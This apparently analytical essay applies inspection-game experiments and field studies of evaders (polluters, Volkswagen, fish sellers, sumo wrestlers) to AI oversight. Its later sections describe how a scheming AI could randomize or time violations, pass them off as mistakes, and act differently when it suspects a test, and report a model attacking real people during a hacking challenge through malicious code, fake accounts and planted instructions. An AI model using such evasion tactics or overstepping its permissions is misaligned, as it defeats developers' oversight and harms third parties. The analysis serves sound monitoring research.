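| | Employer inspects | Employer doesn't inspect |
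|---|---|---|
| Employee works | 20, 30 | 20, 45 |
| Employee shirks | 15, 10 | 35, 5 |

The same two people played each other for at least 70 rounds. In equilibrium, the employee would shirk in 75% of rounds and the employer would inspect in 75%. Employers inspected in 70% of rounds, but employees shirked in only 46%.

At those average rates, an employer earned about 20.8 points per round by inspecting and 26.6 by not inspecting, so employers inspected far more than immediate profit would justify. They may still have had a good reason, because an inspection can discourage the same employee from shirking later.

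Long relationships also allow arrangements without randomness. For example, the employer might never inspect while the employee shirks every fifth round, with both returning to the mixed equilibrium if either breaks the routine. The employee would average 23 points instead of 20, and the employer would tolerate the regular violations because it would average 37 instead of 15.

The other 144 subjects played versions in which the employer could spend up to 5 points to punish or reward the employee, who lost or gained three times as much. A selfish employer playing a single round would never spend points this way, so the predicted shirking rate for one round is still 75%. But shirking fell to 29% when employers could punish, and to 15% when they could give rewards without inspecting first. When employers had to inspect before punishing, employees who received the maximum punishment shirked in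 48% of the following rounds, compared with 50% for those who were caught but not punished. This fits Nosenzo and colleagues' view that punishment works mainly as a threat.

Automatic fines and bonuses are different because the employer doesn't decide whether to apply them. A fine that the employer collects should reduce shirking, as in the tax game. With the payoffs above, a 10-point fine would lower the predicted shirking rate from 75% to 50%. A 5-point bonus that the employer pays to employees found working would make inspecting less attractive and raise the predicted rate from 75% to 80%. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) confirmed that fines reduce violations, but found that bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts.

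A heavier penalty that the inspector doesn't collect should reduce inspections but leave the violation rate unchanged, as in the one-task game between an agent and its developers. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this on 196 people over 30 rounds. In each round, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points to check one potential thief and earned 10 for uncovering a theft. The penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, people steal half the time under either penalty, while the heavier one cuts inspections from 83% to 20%.

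Theft and inspection rates both fell in the experiment. *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* (Rauhut, 2006), an earlier analysis of the same design, reports that the heavier penalty reduced theft by about 21 percentage points and inspections by about 15. The theory predicted reductions of 0 and 63 points.

The thieves responded sensibly to inspectors who adjusted their checking too little, though Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people aren't fully rational. If inspectors check half the time whatever the penalty, each theft gains 2 points on average under the light penalty and loses 7.5 under the heavy one. It is harder to explain why the inspectors kept checking so often under the heavy penalty, when there was less theft to find.

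*Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability* (Dorris and Glimcher, 2004) varied the employer's cost of inspecting instead. Working always paid the employee 0.5. Shirking paid 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 if the employer did. The employer's payoffs made the predicted shirking rate equal to the cost of an inspection, so the rate rose from 10% to 90% as the cost rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The predicted inspection rate was always 50%.

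Five people played against other people, and eight played against a computer that learned from their choices. After 50 practice rounds, they played 150 rounds at each of five inspection costs. Two thirsty monkeys played the same computer for water, choosing by looking at one of two targets.

People and monkeys both shirked more as inspections became more expensive, and their shirking rates against the computer did not differ significantly. But both shirked more than predicted at the two lowest inspection costs, and the monkeys shirked less than predicted at the two highest. Dorris and Glimcher suggest that some of the extra shirking was to gather information. Working pays the same whether or not the employer inspects, so a player can learn the inspection rate only by shirking.

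### The order of the choices

Evidence that players choose in a random order is weaker, and much of it comes from contests in which a pattern would hurt the player. Dorris and Glimcher tested whether choices depended on the previous round when the predicted shirking rate was 50%. Choices departed significantly from chance for three of the eight people who played the computer, and in 6 of the monkeys' 47 blocks of rounds. At the 1% threshold used, a truly random player would show such a departure in fewer than one of 47 blocks on average.

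Chimpanzees in one experiment chose each option about as often as game theory predicts, yet their individual choices were easier to predict than people's. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had mother-and-child pairs compete for food on touch screens. In three games, theory predicted that one of the two players would press the right-hand button 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, and the chimpanzees pressed it 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. In the inspection game, they missed the predicted rates by 2 percentage points on average, while people missed by about 13. But a statistical model based largely on the opponent's past moves predicted the chimpanzees' choices better than it predicted people's. This comparison left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which a player strongly favored one side of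 the screen. The chimpanzees probably came so close to equilibrium because they reacted strongly to their opponents, which also made them easier to predict.

An opponent who exploits patterns can make a player more random. *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, a review, describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys played matching pennies against three computer programs:

- The first program chose each side half the time, whatever the monkey did. The monkeys favored one target, which cost them nothing.
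- The second exploited any preference for one side. The monkeys then chose each side about equally often, but tended to repeat a winning choice and switch after a losing one.
- The third also exploited patterns in the order of choices, and the monkeys' choices became less predictable.

People also have little reason to randomize against an opponent who doesn't adapt. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, had 60 students play one of two games for 200 rounds. Each student played against another student for the first 23 rounds. A computer then secretly replaced the opponent and chose at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

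In one game, the pursuer won 1 point from the evader if both chose left, 2 if both chose right, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses left two-thirds of the time. In the other game, each player chose between a guaranteed point and a gamble that paid 2 or 0 points, and in equilibrium each gambles half the time. Over the last 100 rounds, 41 of the 60 students made choices at rates significantly different from the equilibrium rate, and 26 made choices that were not independent across rounds. Shachat and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, pursuers would spend 27% of rounds and evaders 36% in phases where they always made the same choice.

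Like the agent in the one-task game, these students lost nothing on average by departing from the equilibrium. Shachat and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that players don't stay at the equilibrium when nobody punishes departures from it. It is weaker evidence of how the students would have played against someone looking for patterns.

Of the 26 students whose choices showed patterns, 22 had too many streaks. The best-known human bias is in the opposite direction. People inventing a series of coin tosses usually switch between heads and tails more often than a fair coin, which switches half the time on average, as Wagenaar (1972) reported in the survey *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*. Rapoport and Budescu (1992) found that people came closer to randomness when they played matching pennies than when they tried to imitate a coin (*Generation of Random Series in Two-Person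 Strictly Competitive Games*).

Even a mild habit of switching is fairly easy to detect. An observer who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 150 choices to have an 80% chance of noticing that a player switches 60% of the time instead of 50%. A violator with the same habit would space the violations too evenly.

Professional athletes have more practice and more at stake. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, studied ten matches between top tennis players. The exact payoffs of a serve are unknown, so they tested whether serves to the left and right won equally often, as they should in equilibrium. If one side won more, the server could gain by using it more. The win rates fit the theory well, but the players switched sides too often for their choices to be random.

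*Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) repeated the test on nearly half a million tennis serves from more than 3,000 matches. Win rates were very close to the theory's predictions for men and somewhat less close for women, and better-ranked players came closer to them. Successive serves still weren't fully independent.

Penalty kicks in soccer provide the best evidence of random order. In *Professionals Play Minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) analyzed 1,417 kicks and found that players did equally well with each direction and that their successive choices were independent. A kicker may wait weeks for the next penalty and then face a different goalkeeper, which could make the previous kick easier to ignore. But most of these players had only a few dozen kicks each, too few to reveal a mild habit in any one player.

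The skill may also be specific to the sport. *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (Levitt, List and Reiley, 2010) found that professionals who played unfamiliar games in a laboratory did not follow the equilibrium.

### The intention to randomize

None of these results shows that a player set out to be random. Dorris and Glimcher told their human subjects only to make as much money as possible, and did not show them the payoffs. The subjects learned by trial and error, as the monkeys did, and neither group could have calculated an equilibrium. The people said afterwards that they had chosen voluntarily, but they may have done so without ever thinking about randomness.

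Harsanyi's argument about private reasons applies here too. A tennis player may serve left because the opponent is standing slightly too far to the right, or because the last serve to the right felt weak. A researcher who records only the direction of each serve can't tell whether the player had such a reason or chose at random.

Rauhut tried a more direct measurement in a pilot study with 44 people. Each potential thief could steal from any of ten others in the same round, and an inspector could check any of one person's ten possible thefts. A single round therefore shows the proportion a person chooses, which would otherwise have to be inferred from a long series. But someone who robs four people out of ten may just want that much money, so even this design measures the rate of theft better than the intention behind it.

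### From players to AI systems

The animal experiments suggest that scattered violations can arise without a plan to look random. The monkeys reached roughly the predicted rates because rewards shaped their choices. Developers also train AI models with rewards, so a model that occasionally gained from breaking a rule during training, and was occasionally caught, might learn to break it some of the time. Such violations would not show that the model was trying to imitate error, even if they clearly benefited it.

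The employers who acted as inspectors kept checking when it wasn't profitable, and the inspectors in Rauhut and Junker's experiment responded too little to a change in the penalty. If developers are similarly slow to adapt, a schemer has less reason to randomize, since one fixed choice usually beats a mixture against an inspector who doesn't adjust. *How do people play against Nash opponents in games* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008), an earlier report on the experiment with the secret computer opponent, concluded that auditors are likely to miss the best monitoring rates. Developers can avoid part of this problem by using a random-number generator to choose which runs to check.

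People's difficulty producing random sequences is a poor guide to software, because an AI agent with access to a random-number generator could produce a sequence with neither streaks nor excess switching. Whether language models can randomize well without such a tool is a separate question. Too much switching in an agent's violations would be evidence of a pattern, but its absence would not show that the violations were accidental.

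The stakes in these experiments were also small. Nosenzo and colleagues' subjects earned an average of £13.21 for about 40 minutes. An employee caught shirking earned 5 points less than one who worked, and then played the next round as usual. A schemer that expected developers to retrain it after one violation would have much more to lose, and might comply when a student would take the risk.

A more basic limitation is that these players could not pass off a violation as an honest mistake. Shirking or stealing was a deliberate choice on a screen, and in Nosenzo and colleagues' game the employer could infer it from the payoffs even without an inspection. The experiments therefore test whether people gain from unpredictable timing, but not whether they would use noise as an excuse. An experimenter could test this by randomly turning some honest choices into violations and showing the inspector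 only the result.

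## What real evaders do when auditors may be watching

Evaders outside the laboratory can often look up when the inspector will come or blame a broken machine afterwards, which players in a laboratory inspection game can't do. Researchers have studied these evaders in settings from air pollution to sumo wrestling.

### Waiting until nobody is measuring

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air, and counties that exceed the limit face costly restrictions. To save money, the agency lets many monitoring stations sample the air only once every six days, and it publishes each year's dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements of haze to compare sampling days with the other five. Between 2001 and 2013, the air near 1,193 stations held 1.6% less particulate pollution on sampling days, a gap about as large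 as the one between weekdays and weekends.

Very little else follows a six-day cycle, and the gap appeared only where a reading could lead to a penalty. Zou found no gap around stations that sampled every day, or around more than 800 stations that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day station closed, the gap around it disappeared.

The gap exceeded 7% after a month in which a county's average reading was above the annual limit, and Zou could detect no gap when pollution was far below the limit. Factories don't usually see the previous month's readings, so Zou suspects that local governments coordinated some of the reductions. Cities can issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to start one on a sampling day. But the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings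 in the data, so warnings probably explain a small part of the gap.

An analyst with the satellite data but not the calendar would see air quality change from day to day, mostly with the weather. A 1.6% difference would give them little reason to suspect a rule.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests, which are easy to recognize. According to the notice of violation that the EPA sent the company in September 2015, the software checked steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When these matched the official test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have passed the laboratory test every time it was repeated. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting cars with measuring equipment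 and driving them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen then tried to pass the excess emissions off as a mistake. For more than a year it told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions explained the readings, and it recalled cars for a software update. It admitted the deception only after regulators had tested updated cars, found little improvement and refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation. Volkswagen blamed error even though it had timed its violations perfectly, so the excuse doesn't require violations to be random.

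### Learning the inspector's schedule

Zou had to rely on a schedule the EPA had already chosen. In two other studies, researchers persuaded the authorities to vary the schedule by lottery.

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a trial during the 2015 ban that covered 106 circuits, which are groups of sellers who move together between neighborhood markets during the week. Inspectors were assigned to visit 39 circuits on a predictable weekly schedule and 44 on randomly varied days, and were not assigned to the other 23. A seller caught with illegal hake lost the fish and was fined $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers also sent people posing as customers to try to buy hake, so their data include sales that no inspector saw.

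Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls with hake for sale by 19.2 percentage points, compared with markets assigned no inspections. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6.0 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that sellers learned the predictable schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets.

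Sellers also found ways to get through an inspection. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed it was left over from August, before the ban, though many admitted to the undercover shoppers that it was fresh. The law banned frozen hake too, but inspectors were more lenient about it. As a result, inspections reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 17.8 points but sales of hake in any form by only 13.0 points, which was not statistically significant. An apparent slip would help a scheming AI agent in the same way the August story helped sellers, by giving an inspector who had already found the evidence a reason not to punish.

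Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also argue that frequent inspections can backfire because sellers learn faster from them. Frequent visits reduced sales by 7.0 points and infrequent ones by 16.2, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28). J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, nevertheless ranks infrequent, unpredictable inspection as the most cost-effective strategy in its summary, *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*. The fish service has since made its inspections less predictable.

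The second trial took place in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where police had almost never checked drivers for alcohol. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, asked the chief of each police station to name the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations then held all their evening checkpoints on the best road, while others moved between all three at random. A control group of stations had no checkpoint campaign.

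Over the campaign and the 90 days after it, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% across all the stations with checkpoints. (In the paper's detailed results, these figures are averages for both kinds of checkpoint, although the abstract attributes them to the rotating ones alone.) Most of the improvement came from the stations with rotating checkpoints.

| Outcome | Predictable enforcement | Unpredictable enforcement | Is the difference statistically clear? |
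|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls selling hake, Chile | −6.0 points, not significant | −19.2 points | Yes |
| Night accidents, Rajasthan | No significant change | −35% | Yes |
| Night deaths, Rajasthan | No significant change | −36%, borderline | No |

This may be because drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. In the police records, officers on the fixed roads caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they held checkpoints more often, while the rotating roads had no such drop. It is less clear where the drivers went. At the end of the campaign, every station was asked to hold one checkpoint on its second-best road. Stations that had previously checked only their best road caught 32% fewer drunk drivers on that second road than the control stations did. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who had met the police on one road expected to meet them on the other too.

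Unpredictable enforcement isn't always better. Using a model of how drivers learn, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that if drivers had known the police strategy from the start, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the best road. Drivers in Rajasthan began with mistaken beliefs, so the best campaign under the model lasts 100 days, to convince them that the police are checking everywhere.

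In both trials, the inspectors randomized. The results show that evaders exploit a schedule when they can learn it, but provide little evidence about whether evaders randomize when they can't. A hake seller facing unpredictable inspections could stop selling, sell every day and accept the risk, or sell on random days. The undercover shoppers visited each circuit about three times during the ban, which is too few to tell these patterns apart for any one seller. In the Indian model, drivers do behave partly at random, but only because each driver has changing reasons to go out or stay home that the police can't see. Harsanyi described this kind of randomness, which requires no intention to be unpredictable.

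### When attackers become harder to predict

The closest field evidence of evaders randomizing comes from the war in Afghanistan. In *Rebel Capacity and Combat Tactics*, Sonin and Wright (2020) analyzed declassified US military records of 28,678 attacks between 2006 and 2014, mostly with rockets and mortars. They chose these weapons because the attackers decide when to fire them, whereas the timing of an ambush also depends on when a convoy passes.

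For each district and fighting season with at least five attacks, Sonin and Wright compared the hours of the attacks with thousands of randomly shuffled versions. The real record would look very different from the shuffled ones if, for example, half the attacks came in the same two hours of the day, but it would be hard to tell apart from them if the attacks were scattered around the clock.

In one model of rebel attacks, the timing depends on what the rebels know about a base's defenses. The government can defend the base for only part of the day, so it picks the hours at random. Rebels who know nothing about those hours can do no better than attack at random too, while rebels with good information concentrate their attacks when the base is vulnerable. In Uruzgan province, for example, insurgents watched one base for weaknesses and then fired rockets at particular times of day.

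The data broadly fit this model. Attacks were more concentrated after good opium harvests, which the Taliban taxed. This link was more than four times as strong in districts where rebels had been caught spying on troops and bases at the start of the period. The timing became more random in two situations:

- After heavy losses. An increase of one standard deviation in rebel casualties went with an increase of 0.12 standard deviations in the measure of randomness. Sonin and Wright reason that a weakened group can't afford the losses that predictable attacks bring.
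- Under government surveillance. Attacks were less concentrated where government forces carried out more operations to monitor the rebels, who then had more to fear from a visible pattern.

The second result matches what game theory predicts for an evader whose opponent looks for patterns and adapts, but it is also the weakest part of the evidence. Sonin and Wright's model covers a single round of attacks, so it doesn't include a government that learns from earlier ones. Nobody assigned surveillance or losses at random, although Sonin and Wright adjust for the amount of fighting. Surveillance may also have blocked attacks at the rebels' favorite hours, leaving the rest scattered without any commander having planned it. Even if a test finds no pattern in the hours, the attacks may still follow a cue that isn't in the records.

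*Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics* (Sonin and Wright 2024), the published version of the study, leaves the results on losses and government surveillance out of its main text. It measures rebel income by how well the weather and soil suited opium. On average, the estimated effect of income on the timing of attacks is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect is clear only where rebels had spied on government forces, where more income made attacks more concentrated in time. The evidence that rebels time attacks to exploit weaknesses is therefore stronger than the evidence that they deliberately randomize, which is tentative.

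Insurgents also can't pass off a rocket attack as an accident, so randomizing their attacks makes future ones harder to prevent but doesn't help them deny that past ones were deliberate.

### Violations that pass for mistakes

Local governments in the United States run many of their own pollution monitors, so one that turned off a monitor to hide bad air could blame a breakdown. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to stop recording on days when local governments were warning residents about bad air. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas. A conventional 5% threshold would flag about 65 monitors by chance alone, so they used statistical methods designed for large numbers of comparisons.

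Each shutdown of an air monitor, taken alone, looks like an equipment failure. The timing is evidence that some shutdowns are deliberate, because a worn-out pump shouldn't fail more often when a high reading would have serious consequences for the monitor's operator. But this inference depends on ruling out innocent explanations. If hot weather both worsened the air and damaged the equipment, accidental shutdowns would show the same pattern.

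The same method exposed match-fixing in sumo, where a deliberate loss looks like an ordinary defeat. A top-level wrestler fights 15 matches in a tournament and rises in the rankings if he wins at least eight. Duggan and Levitt calculated in *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002) that the eighth win moves a wrestler up about 11 places, roughly four times as much as a typical win. A wrestler who already has eight wins therefore gives up little by losing to an opponent who has seven.

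Duggan and Levitt examined about 32,000 matches from 1989 to 2000. If every match were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%. Levitt and Stephen Dubner give a more direct comparison in *Freakonomics* (2005). Based on past results, wrestlers with 7–7 records on the last day of a tournament would be expected to beat opponents with 8–6 records 48.7% of the time. They won 79.6% of the time.

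When a wrestler who had badly needed a win next met the same opponent with nothing special at stake, he won only about 40% of the time. Repaying a favor would explain that worse result, but honest extra effort in the earlier match would not. The excess wins also disappeared when the Japanese media were paying close attention to match-fixing. In 2011, police found text messages on wrestlers' phones arranging the results of matches, and the sumo association canceled its March tournament.

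The wrestlers' losses were triggered violations, because they depended on the opponent's record and on who was watching. An analyst who ignored both would have seen only ordinary defeats. A wrestler who arranged wins at random points in the tournament would have been much harder to catch, but would usually have gained only a few places from each win. To look random, a violator has to act at some moments when the violation is worth little and pass up some of the best ones.

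Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for signs that teachers had changed their students' test answers, using the answers of Chicago schoolchildren in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000. One sign was a class's scores rising sharply in one year and dropping back in the next, since real learning should mostly last. The other was an improbable pattern in the answers, such as many students in a class giving the same answers to a run of consecutive questions. Either sign alone can have an innocent cause, because a class may have a good year or a teacher may have covered one topic especially well.

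The two signs appeared together far more often than they would if they were unrelated. Jacob and Levitt used that excess to estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. Cheating was more common where incentives to raise scores were stronger. In 2002 the school system let them check the method by retesting selected classes under outside supervision. Scores fell by more than a full grade level in the classes they suspected of cheating, but hardly changed in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers.

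Part of the evidence here was a lack of variation in the answers. Children who answer for themselves make different mistakes, and a teacher who fills in the same answers on many sheets removes some of those differences.

Too much variation can also be suspicious. Since 2009, anti-doping agencies have tracked individual athletes' blood values, including hemoglobin concentration and the share of newly formed red blood cells, in a record called the athlete biological passport. A statistical model uses an athlete's earlier results to calculate the range that should contain 99% of future ones if the athlete is healthy and doesn't dope. Experts review any result outside that range and look for a combination that doping would explain, such as high hemoglobin with few new cells, which can follow a blood transfusion.

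Anti-doping agencies can ban an athlete for an abnormal blood profile without finding a drug. They need experts to review the profile because 1% of clean results will also fall outside the athlete's expected range, and altitude training, illness or a badly stored sample might be the cause. Still, erratic results give an athlete less cover when the inspector knows how much that athlete's blood normally varies.

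All of these methods need a large set of comparable records. An inspector with only one case usually investigates it to tell whether it was a mistake or a deliberate act. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008), in *The Importance of Distinguishing Errors from Irregularities in Restatement Research*, studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. Many earlier studies had treated such corrections as a sign of fraud, although a large share fix honest mistakes. Hennes and colleagues classified a misstatement as deliberate if the company called it a fraud or an irregularity, if US authorities investigated it, or if there was another independent investigation, such as one by the board's audit committee.

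Share prices fell by about 14% on average when a company announced a correction classified as deliberate, and by about 2% for the others. This suggests that the classification captures a real difference, but investors read the same announcements as the researchers, so their reaction is not independent proof of intent. The rule also counts a fraud as an honest error if nobody suspects or investigates it.

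### Why a successful randomizer would be hard to find

Timing is much better documented in these cases than randomizing. Local authorities, carmakers, fish sellers and wrestlers all acted when the risk was low or the reward was high. The attackers in Afghanistan did the same when they had good information, and the signs that they randomized come from situations where they were weak or closely watched. This fits the theory, in which randomizing mainly helps violators who can't tell when it is safe to act. The evaders who used mistakes as cover, such as Volkswagen and the sumo wrestlers, still chose when to cheat.

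The imbalance comes partly from how researchers find evaders. They look for a link between violations and something they can measure, such as a calendar, an inspection schedule or a wrestler's record. A violator who acts at random, at a rate close to the normal rate of error, leaves no such link. Suppose 1,000 evaders time their violations and another 1,000 randomize, and researchers expose half of the first group but only 2% of the second. The published record will then contain 500 evaders who used timing and 20 who randomized, so a reader would conclude that 96% of evaders rely on timing, when the true share is half.

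This problem affects some of these studies less than others. The satellite measured the air whether or not anyone was breaking a rule, and the undercover shoppers in Chile recorded sales that inspectors missed. Such data can show the total amount of evasion, but they can't identify a randomizer unless they cover the same person or company over many opportunities to evade.

The evidence on timing is also affected by selection, because researchers chose these settings when they already knew or suspected what the cue might be. An evader who relies on a cue that nobody recorded will look random, and may not appear in the data as an evader at all. The shortage of known randomizers is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare, and some violators who seem to act at random may be following a cue.

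## What AI models have been seen to do

Unlike those who studied polluters or wrestlers, a researcher who suspects that an AI model is following a hidden cue can run the same model on the same task many times, change one detail, and read the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have used these methods to measure how well models randomize, how often they recognize a test, and how much their misconduct varies across runs of the same scenario.

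### Games that call for randomness

Chance plays a part in most of the text a language model produces, so randomizing might seem easy for it. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. They played a lopsided version of matching pennies. In one set of payoffs, with Row's prize first:

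| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time and Column chooses Left one time in eight. Row's rate depends only on Column's payoffs, so cutting the $80 prize to $20 would not change it. Similarly, the agent's violation rate in the one-task inspection game depended only on the developers' payoffs.

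The models responded to their own prize instead. When they reasoned before answering, all six chose Top in at least 95% of their replies as Row with the large prize. Similarly, 96% of people chose Top in a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt.

With the small prize, the models nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did this in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, and the three commercial models did it in at least 348 of 360. Because Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, the models chose Top in about half of their replies, which matched perfect play. To an observer who didn't record the order, the choices would have looked like fair coin flips, but anyone who reran a single prompt would have seen the same answer almost every time.

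Ignorance of game theory doesn't explain this. Foster read a sample of replies and found that Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku 5.5 often worked out the correct mixture and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, but then chose Top "since I have to pick one".

Foster also removed the opponent and told the models how often to choose each of two letters. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter, so a letter they were supposed to choose 10% of the time never appeared. At 50-50, most models that could see their earlier choices alternated between the letters. Gemma 4 produced 48 series of ten choices and used each letter exactly five times in all of them, while a fair coin would split evenly in only about 12 of the 48.

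With a tool that returned random numbers, all six models came close to the rates Foster asked for. In the game, though, they had to decide whether to use it. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions with the small prize and in only 7% with the larger prizes. Even with the tool available, an opponent who studied a model's choices could have earned 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six.

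The description of the game also affects how models play it. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) presented a similar game as a business decision about where to position a product. The models were then far less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution, and tried to guess what the opponent would expect them to do.

In Foster's results, models that were not asked to randomize usually settled on one action, even after calculating that the equilibrium was a mixed strategy. This does not show that a schemer would be unable to randomize. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (Serrano et al., 2026) found that frontier models can keep an action to a low target rate when asked.

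### Recognizing a test

A model that can tell when nobody is checking may not need to randomize its behavior. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example of a model changing its plan because it suspected a test. Claude 3.7 was answering biology questions and had read that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, but then reasoned that the situation "seems like a test of ethical behavior" and submitted the correct ones.

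Newer models suspect tests far more often than older ones. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an evaluation in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. In another AISI evaluation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the older Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time.

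A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits. Investigators examine the model's internal activity and count a transcript only if treating the situation as a test shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that counted was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the change in behavior, so readers can't tell how much better the model behaves when it suspects a test.

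How useful such suspicions are to a schemer depends on how often it also has them in real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of tests but in only 1% of real tasks, and violates whenever it has no suspicion. It would then violate in 4% of tests and 99% of real tasks. A model that randomized and took the same risk in each test would violate in only 4% of real tasks. Over 10,000 real tasks, the first model would commit 9,900 violations and the second 400. A schemer that can trust its suspicions therefore has much more reason to act on them than to randomize. But even the first model would have less than a 2% chance of getting through 100 tests without a violation, if its lapses were independent.

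If the model also suspected a test in 96% of real tasks, acting on its suspicions would produce 400 violations in 10,000 real tasks, the same number as randomizing, because its suspicions wouldn't help it tell tests from real tasks. It would comply if it were convinced each time that developers were watching, but if it were only unsure, it could benefit from randomizing, like the absent-minded driver. Keeping it unsure still helps developers a lot. Kovařík and colleagues calculate that 1,000 tests that a misaligned coding assistant couldn't distinguish from real use would catch it about 63% of the time. An assistant that passed them all would insert an average of only ten flaws in 10,000 uses, assuming that it gained nothing from complying.

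The 96% figure comes from tests, so it doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 suspects it is being tested during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a related figure from OpenAI, whose models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. If the same model suspected a test much more often in tests than in real use, its suspicion would be a useful cue that it was being tested. But some of the gap between these two figures must come from the tasks, because hacking contests look more like tests than office work does.

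A model may also draw the wrong conclusion from a suspicion. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs. A model may be less careful if it believes its surroundings are fake, since it expects no one to get hurt, but more careful if it believes someone is testing its conduct.

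### One challenge, many runs

UK AISI built those challenges after a serious incident. In July 2026, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network but could also access the real internet. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, a model had acted against real people or organizations without permission. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and planted hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants.

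Nine of 43 runs is 21%. If each run is scored 0 or 1, error-incoherence is 0.79, so most of the error is variance. But the steps in the worst run served one purpose across many actions.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) summarizes the next experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues. During a long task, the software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. They repeated this 25 times for each number of clarifications.

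With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared a further one in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25. These runs can't be compared directly with the original 43, because they all begin in the middle of one attack. But they suggest that chance mainly affected whether a run got that far, rather than whether Mythos 5 then continued. It had found the maintainer's project by searching for words related to the challenge, and a slightly different search might have found nothing to attack.

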